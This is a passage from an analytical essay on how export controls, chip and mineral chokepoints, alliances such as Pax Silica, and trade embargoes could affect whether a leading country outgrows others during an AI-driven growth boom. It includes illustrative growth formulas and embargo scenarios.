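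Forethought applies similar reasoning to whole countries. If a leader with more than half of world output could outgrow the others without trade, it could threaten to stop trading. The others might then accept a deal that spared everyone the short-term loss from ending trade but still let the leader outgrow them. The threat is convincing only if the leader could keep growing without their goods. A leader that could not make lithography machines would have much less to gain from ending trade.

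### What could the leader withhold?

The chip suppliers depend on American customers indirectly as well as through direct sales. ASML gets only about 16 percent of its revenue from the United States, but chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea use its machines largely to make chips for American companies. SK Hynix and Samsung would also struggle to find other buyers for all their high-bandwidth memory. This leverage would weaken if Chinese or European AI companies started buying chips on the same scale.

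Finance gives the United States another way to pressure its allies. After Britain and France invaded Egypt in 1956 to retake the Suez Canal, the American government refused to support the pound and opposed an International Monetary Fund loan to Britain. Within weeks, Britain agreed to withdraw. The Netherlands and Germany are less exposed because they use the euro, but their companies still need dollars and American banks. When the United States renewed its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the French oil company Total gave up a large Iranian gas project, although European governments wanted trade with Iran to continue.

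Military protection may be the United States' strongest lever over Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. In the mid-1970s South Korea dropped a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after American officials warned that the plan was endangering the alliance. But the United States could carry out such a threat only once. A country that had lost American protection would have less reason to cooperate, and other allies would doubt their own guarantees.

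China has a large market and refines most of the world's rare earths, but it does not protect any of the main chip suppliers. It could offer to reduce its military pressure on Taiwan, though Taiwan would have little reason to trust the offer because China could resume the pressure after getting the chips.

### How does American law reach ASML's machines?

The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to some foreign goods made with American technology, software or tools. The rule has several versions, and according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), each covers particular combinations of goods, destinations, buyers and uses. Two versions from October 2022 cover advanced chips and supercomputers for China.

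In December 2024 the bureau added versions for chipmaking tools. These cover some tools simply because the tools contain a chip that nobody could have made without American technology. Almost every modern machine contains chips, and almost every chipmaker uses American tools or software, so in principle the United States could claim control over nearly any chipmaking tool in the world.

The United States had not controlled many of ASML's machines because it exempted foreign goods with less than 25 percent American content. Bits&Chips (2023) reports that new American rules ended this exemption for the NXT:1980Di, ASML's least advanced immersion machine, which the Dutch government had not restricted. In September 2024 the Netherlands began requiring its own licences for more DUV machines, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Netherlands Expands Chip Equipment Controls; ASML Expects No Impact*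 (2024).

The United States has often used the rule as a threat to make allies tighten their own controls. Van Gerven (2024) described reports in July that the American government might apply it to companies like ASML, which were still servicing machines in advanced Chinese fabs. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that the next rule would exempt them. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024) lists 33 exempt countries, including the Netherlands, Germany and Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan. Despite the exemption, Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, later threatened unilateral action if the Netherlands and Japan did not follow American policy, according to Bits&Chips' *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*.

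The MATCH Act would attach a deadline to that threat. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion in ASML sales is at risk. IO+ also reports that the European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has objected that allies should agree on export restrictions by consulting each other.

In the bargaining example, being able to block the toolmaker's other sales raises the leader's income from 37.5 to 60. The foreign direct product rule could have this effect on ASML, which could otherwise hold out and sell to a Chinese AI developer later. But the rule can't make ASML sell to an American company. If the Dutch government refused to license exports to the United States, the American government could respond by blocking ASML's sales everywhere else. ASML would lose most of its business, but TSMC and SK Hynix, which make chips that American companies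 need, would also get no new machines.

China's suspended rule on foreign goods containing its rare earths would work in a similar way.

### Can a country use access to its AI as leverage?

Both governments have recently treated AI itself as an export they might restrict. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic block all foreign citizens, wherever they lived, from its newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Anthropic said the department had cited a risk that the models could be compromised and fall into the wrong hands. Binder notes that the control on Fable 5 came days after its release and was temporary.

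The department was apparently concerned with security, not bargaining. Still, the order showed that a government could cut off foreign users almost at once. The order made no exception for citizens of allied countries.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers technology for models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use the model through a website or app. The draft exempts technology that is already public, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export. Until the list is final, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future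 of Chinese AI* (2026).

A model's owner can immediately cut off companies that use it over the internet, but companies with their own copy can keep using it. China has released many of its best models for anyone to download, so it has less leverage from blocking access than the United States does.

The value of AI access depends on how good the alternatives are and how fast the economy is growing. Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. By the same arithmetic, if losing the leader's AI set such an economy back by six months, its output would be 29 percent lower than otherwise. At today's growth rates in rich countries, a six-month delay would lower output by only about 1 percent.

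Withholding AI would also hurt the leader. Forethought expects that a ban on foreign sales would greatly reduce American AI companies' revenue and could send their customers to Chinese competitors. If the leader offered more access instead, foreign companies could train their own models on the AI's answers or use it to copy American products, and the leader might lose the technological advantage it was trying to protect.

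### Could a bloc avoid the problem?

A country that allied with its suppliers would not have to replace them. Together, the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can make almost everything in the AI chip supply chain. The United States and its allies already meet Davidson's condition of producing more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the most likely way for a leader to outgrow others is for such a bloc to extend its controls on AI chips and leave authoritarian countries behind.

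The bloc would still need Chinese magnets, battery materials and solar cells, or substitutes for them. If it had 55 percent of world output and countries outside it lost nothing when trade stopped, it would remain the larger side unless it lost more than 18 percent of its output. Bogmans and colleagues estimated that losing most rare earths and magnets would reduce output in the United States, Germany and Japan by less than 2 percent each in the first year. The bigger danger would be slower growth while the bloc built its own refineries and factories.

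The European Union produces about a sixth of world output, and without it the bloc's share would probably fall below half. European governments could therefore demand a large share of the gains, and so could any member that controlled a chokepoint.

An alliance solves the problem for the bloc as a whole, but the United States would still depend on its allies. Forethought expects most manufacturing in a boom to happen outside the United States, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. Other governments could then tax much of the new output. If the United States later tried to outgrow its allies, they could still refuse to sell to it. Forethought suggests that AI might help members make binding promises not to break away, but it thinks a shared ideology is more likely to keep them together.

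### What has Pax Silica done?

The closest thing to such a bloc is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes its aim as building a coalition to compete with China on AI supply chains. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads it, wants "American-led systems" to become the global default, according to a transcript from the Hudson Institute. He also warned that opponents were using dependency "as a leash". If American-led systems became the default, other members would depend on American AI in much the same way.

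According to The National, Pax Silica had 24 members by late June 2026, including Japan, South Korea, India, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and the European Union. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, was not on the newspaper's list. Gore-Langton reports that the Dutch government attended the launch but waited to sign until it could join with its European partners.

Membership in Pax Silica requires little, since the European Commission says the founding declaration is a political statement and not legally binding, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) in China's state-run Global Times. French critics have called the project an attempt to "colonize Europe".

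In November 2026 ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that they agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technologies and infrastructure and promised to protect them together. They also proposed five working groups, including ones on supply chains and security. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain.

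The Netherlands, which makes EUV machines, and Germany, which makes their mirrors, did not sign. The signatories were Japan, South Korea, the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain.

Pax Silica has so far produced more agreements than equipment. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains, which is enough for only one EUV machine. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the money the government had committed or spent. It also found no confirmed recipient for a grant of up to $50 million to check and speed up cargo through Panama. None of these projects would oblige a member to keep selling to the others in a crisis.

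### Could the leader use force?

A leading country that could not buy an essential input might try to seize it. In 1941 the United States, Britain and the Dutch government in exile cut off most of Japan's oil, and within months Japan invaded the Dutch East Indies for its oil. Japan captured the oilfields, but American submarines later sank many of the tankers carrying the oil home.

Oil fields are easier to seize than the capacity to make lithography machines. An army that occupied ASML's factories would still need the company's engineers, its German mirrors and hundreds of other suppliers. Taiwan's fabs also depend on foreign chemicals, parts and servicing. The leading country could more easily take over foreign-owned plants on its own soil, such as TSMC's in Arizona, though these would also need supplies from abroad.

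Nuclear weapons limit what the leading country could gain by threatening force. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made this argument in an exchange with Davidson, who posted it on LessWrong. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either country. Before nuclear weapons, a state needed a large economy to defend itself. Now even a poor state can deter a much richer one if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a first attack for it to strike back.

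Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. He replied that a country with such a large economic lead would also gain a huge lead in technology, which would probably let it destroy or disable its rivals' nuclear weapons eventually. He called this more speculative, and neither of them estimated how long it would take.

Nuclear deterrence offers less protection to the states with the most control over chip supplies. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have no nuclear weapons of their own, and all of them rely on American help to deter an attack. That makes it risky for them to join an embargo on the United States. If China were the leader, American protection would make an embargo much safer for them.

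## How long would an embargo have to last to change the outcome?

An embargo would slow the leader only after its stocks ran out, and only until it could make its own replacements. In one illustrative case, where the United States loses foreign chips and chipmaking tools, the slowdown begins about 17 months after the cut-off and ends just over three and a half years after it. The states refusing to trade would lose growth from the first day, so they might have to hold out for more than two years before the United States lost any ground to them.

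### Would both sides lose equally?

In Davidson's example of a sudden break in trade, every country's output falls to a third of its previous level, so their shares of world output don't change. Forethought adds that the loss could be very short-lived. If output eventually doubled every week, a few weeks of slower growth might seem worth accepting for economic dominance.

At that speed, an economy would recover from a threefold loss in 11 days. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy, recovery would take nearly two years. Under Davidson's own equation, in which a smaller economy also grows more slowly, recovery would take about 3.4 years from the same starting rate.

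Trade models give losses much smaller than two-thirds of output. *Decoupling Global Value Chains* puts the loss to the United States from bringing home all its supply chains at 1.6 percent. But these models, like the standard formula for the gains from trade, assume that no import is essential.

The assumption of equal losses is also doubtful. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, simulated a complete break in trade within each of 3,160 pairs of countries. In the median pair, one country lost 4.4 times as large a share of its output as the other. The losses were close to equal in only one pair in seven.

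Other studies have looked at larger breaks in trade. *What if?* (Baqaee, Hinz and colleagues, 2023) models a split between the G7 countries and their allies on one side and China and Russia on the other. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimated the first-year cost of a war over Taiwan, including damage to shipping and financial markets. Taiwan News reports on a confidential 2022 Semiconductor Industry Association forecast of the cost of losing Taiwan's chips. The studies measure losses in slightly different ways.

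| Event | Loss to the United States | Loss to China |
|---|---|---|
| The two countries stop trading (Bhattathiripad and Veetil) | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| The G7 and its allies split from China and Russia, long run (Baqaee and colleagues) | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| War over Taiwan, first year (Bloomberg Economics) | 6.6% | 11% |
| Loss of Taiwan's chips (Taiwan News) | 11% | 16% |

China loses more than the United States in every row. But about 60 percent of China's loss in the first row comes from losing customers, compared with 38 percent of the American loss. A booming economy could use many of the unsold goods to build more factories. Missing inputs alone cause losses of about 0.5 percent for China and 0.3 percent for the United States.

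None of these cases is a general embargo, in which the leader loses every supplier while each of the other states loses only one trading partner. Baqaee and colleagues calculate that Germany, for example, would permanently lose 1.3 percent of its national spending if the West stopped trading with China and Russia. It would lose 9 percent if the European Union stopped trading with everyone else, and 32 percent if Germany traded with nobody. A general embargo would therefore probably hurt the leader more than most of the states taking part.

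### Would gradual decoupling avoid the damage?

Davidson thinks a leader might separate from other economies gradually, so that its output kept rising, but more slowly than with trade. An economy that was already growing fast could do this. If separation took four years and left output two-thirds lower than it would have been with trade, it would reduce the growth rate by about 0.27 a year. An economy growing at 0.59 a year would still grow at 0.32. Its output would fall only if the same separation took less than about 1.9 years.

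Cutting trade ties gradually also reduces the loss, because companies have time to find other suppliers. In the model by Baqaee and colleagues, a sudden break with China and Russia costs Germany 5 percent in the first few months, but spreading the break over three years avoids that deep initial fall. Attinasi, Boeckelmann and Meunier (2025) find that decoupling costs about five times as much in the short run as in the long run.

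The leading country can gradually reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers only if it starts before other states impose an embargo. China may be doing this already. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, Chinese regulators are considering a ban on companies such as Huawei and Alibaba using foreign fabs to make their advanced chips. The United States is also building fabs, but the Stimson Center thinks American chip production is unlikely to keep pace with demand.

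### What does a delay cost?

Suppose the leader's growth falls from g to e for D years and then recovers. Its output, as a share of what it would have been without the embargo, is:

Remaining share = exp(−(g − e)D)

If an embargo cuts growth from 0.59 to 0.1 a year for three years, the leader ends up at 23 percent of the level it would have reached without the embargo (2.718 raised to the power −1.47). It stays at 23 percent after growth recovers, because it then grows at the same rate as it would have without the embargo. This puts the leader about two and a half years behind where it would have been.

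| Growth during the shortage | Share left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 76% | 64% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 42% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 23% | 9% |

Five years of growth at 0.5 set the leader back about as much as one year at 0.1. An embargo on something the leader can replace at a high price would therefore have to last much longer to change the outcome than one on something it cannot replace at all.

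The formula assumes that growth returns to its old rate. Under Davidson's equation, growth would restart more slowly, and the leader would keep falling further behind its original path.

### What if the other states slow down too?

The states refusing to trade would lose a customer, and the leader might retaliate by cutting off its AI and robots. Suppose this reduces their growth rate by b for as long as the embargo lasts. The leader's stocks last S years, and its growth rate then falls by a. After an embargo of T years, the leader has lost ground to the other states if a(T − S) is greater than bT. If a is larger than b, this happens once:

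T > aS / (a − b)

The table assumes that the leader's stocks last one year and that its growth then falls by 0.49, from 0.59 to 0.1.

| Fall in the other states' growth rate | Length of embargo before the leader loses ground |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 year |
| 0.1 | 1.3 years |
| 0.2 | 1.7 years |
| 0.3 | 2.6 years |
| 0.4 | 5.4 years |
| 0.49 or more | Never |

Retaliation could therefore more than double the time the other states must hold out, but it would also cost the leader some income. A study of a split between East and West, summarised by the Kiel research centre KCG, found that retaliating is never the best response because it raises the cost to both sides. That is true for a country that wants the highest income, but a leader that cares more about staying ahead might accept the extra cost if retaliation hurt the other states more than it hurt the leader.

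### Three illustrative scenarios

According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), a country's power over a chokepoint depends partly on how much stock buyers hold, how long they need to approve another supplier and how long new factories take to build. The three scenarios compare how long stocks last with how long replacement takes. They are illustrations, not forecasts, and they share these assumptions:

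- Robots can already build robots when the embargo starts, and the leader's economy is growing at 0.59 a year.
- AI cuts the time needed for replacement to 30 percent of what people would need, as in the earlier example where AI did 70 percent of the work almost instantly.
- The leader's growth returns to 0.59 as soon as it has replacements.
- The states imposing the embargo lose 0.2 from their growth rate while it lasts, because the leader retaliates.

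| | United States loses foreign chips and chip tools | United States loses Chinese minerals and components | China loses all remaining foreign chip inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks last | 1.4 years | 0.5 years | 1 year |
| Growth after stocks run out | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Replacement at human speed | 12 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| Replacement with AI | 3.6 years | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |
| Leader's output compared with no embargo | 34% | 75% | 58% |
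| Length of embargo before the leader loses ground | 2.4 years | Never, because replacements come first | 1.7 years |

### Scenario 1: The United States loses foreign chips and chip tools

Most American chips would keep working, but the country could add very few new ones. The scenario assumes the United States could double the computing available to its growing industries by taking it from other uses, such as advertising. It also assumes that better software reduces the need for computing by about 10 percent a year and that the economy needs computing in fixed proportion to everything else. On these assumptions, the existing chips can support 1.4 years of normal growth. After that, the economy can grow only as fast as software improves.

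Replacement would take 12 years at human speed: ten to develop good lithography machines for older process nodes and two to equip enough fabs.

Software progress has the largest effect on the result. If software improved by 10 percent a year, which is slow by recent standards, the United States would end up with 34 percent of the output it would have had without the embargo. If software halved the need for computing every two years, that figure would be 83 percent. If software halved it every year, a lack of new chips wouldn't slow growth at all.

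The outcome also depends on spare computing power. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, reports that AI companies are so short of computing power that they have to limit customers' use, raise prices or cut research. If the United States could not free any computing power from other uses, it would end up with only 17 percent.

Even a successful embargo might only slow the United States' rise. Suppose the United States starts with 25 percent of world output, and other countries grow at a rate of 0.3 a year with access to American AI and 0.1 without it. With open trade, the United States passes half of world output after 3.8 years. If an embargo lasts until the United States has replacements for the blocked imports, that takes five years.

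That delay could still change the outcome if other countries used it to develop their own AI. If they too began growing at 0.59 after four years, the American share would stop rising at about 43 percent, whereas without the embargo it would have passed half by then. If growth were superexponential, this difference in share could determine which side outgrew the other.

### Scenario 2: The United States loses Chinese minerals and components

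American manufacturers would run short sooner than in the chip scenario, but they have more substitutes and the missing industries are easier to build. In this scenario, stocks and indirect imports last six months. Growth then falls only to 0.3, because factories can still make weaker motors without rare earths and buy some components elsewhere.

No country has lost these goods completely for years, so the times are guesses. The closest precedent is Japan's rare-earth shortage of 2010. Baqaee and colleagues describe how Japanese glassmakers began to recycle cerium, a rare earth used for polishing, while some headphone makers stopped using rare earths. New foreign producers took two years to enter the market, even though they had started investing long before the embargo. The cost to the Japanese economy was fairly small, but Japan was not trying to double its motor output every year.

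The result depends mainly on how much American retaliation would hurt China. If retaliation reduced Chinese growth by 0.2 a year, China would lose about as much as the United States. But China has its own AI models and already manages without many American chips, so the harm might be smaller. If retaliation reduced Chinese growth by only 0.05 a year, the United States would begin to lose ground after about seven months and would end up 19 percent smaller relative to China than it would have been with trade.

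The outcome also depends on how well the United States can substitute for the missing goods. If growth stopped completely during the shortage, the country would end up with 55 percent of the output it would have had without the shortage, instead of 75 percent.

### Scenario 3: China loses all remaining foreign chip inputs

Chinese fabs could keep running on stored photoresist and spare parts. In the scenario, these supplies last a year and growth then falls to 0.1. China would need less time than the United States to replace what it had lost, because it already has many fabs and its own early immersion lithography machines.

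The most important assumption is how long Chinese toolmakers would need to develop replacements at human speed. If they needed only three years, AI would cut that to about 11 months, so the replacements would arrive before the stocks ran out and the embargo would have almost no effect. If they needed 12 years, China would end up with 28 percent of the output it would have had without the embargo, instead of 58 percent.

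Ordinary trade models give much smaller losses. *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (2022) estimates losses of 0.4 to 1.9 percent from a split limited to electronic equipment and 8 to 12 percent from a split covering all goods. The scenario's loss is far larger because China misses more than a year of very fast growth. If its economy were growing at 5 percent a year, a complete halt in growth for 1.1 years would leave it only about 5 percent smaller than otherwise.

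### Does it matter whether robots can already build robots?

An embargo could also start four years before robots can build robots. The leader would have little growth to lose at that stage and could start replacing imports, but only as fast as people can work. The table assumes that the leader has used up its stocks by the time the boom is due to begin.

| Scenario | Embargo starts after robots can build robots | Embargo starts four years before | Four years before, and the boom comes a year late |
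|---|---|---|---|
| United States loses chips and tools | 34% | 31% | 20% |
| United States loses minerals and components | 75% | 92% | No delay assumed |
| China loses chip inputs | 58% | 64% | 42% |

The percentages again compare the leader's output with what it would have been without an embargo. Starting the minerals embargo early makes it much weaker, because the United States has time to build nearly all the refineries and factories it needs. The effect of a chip embargo depends on whether the shortage delays the boom. Some delay is likely, because AI companies need chips to develop the AI that would run the robots. Nobody knows how long the delay would be, since better software might make up for much of the missing computing power.

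An early embargo also has to last longer. To keep the United States short of chips until it had replacements, other states would have to refuse to sell for about 6.4 years instead of 3.6. For the first four of those years, they would be giving up trade without knowing whether the boom would come.

The embargo would do less damage at the start of the boom than the scenarios suggest. Binder expects the first doubling of electricity output to take about four years, a growth rate of 0.17 a year. If a shortage reduced growth from that rate to 0.1, each year of shortage would make the leader's output 7 percent lower than it would have been without the shortage, compared with 39 percent once the economy was growing at 0.59.

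Later in the boom, the output lost to an embargo depends on whether replacement speeds up as much as growth does. If growth and replacement both became ten times as fast, and stocks lasted a tenth as long, the leader would lose the same share of its output in a tenth of the time. But a mirror that takes a year to test would still take a year, and by then the economy might be doubling every few weeks.
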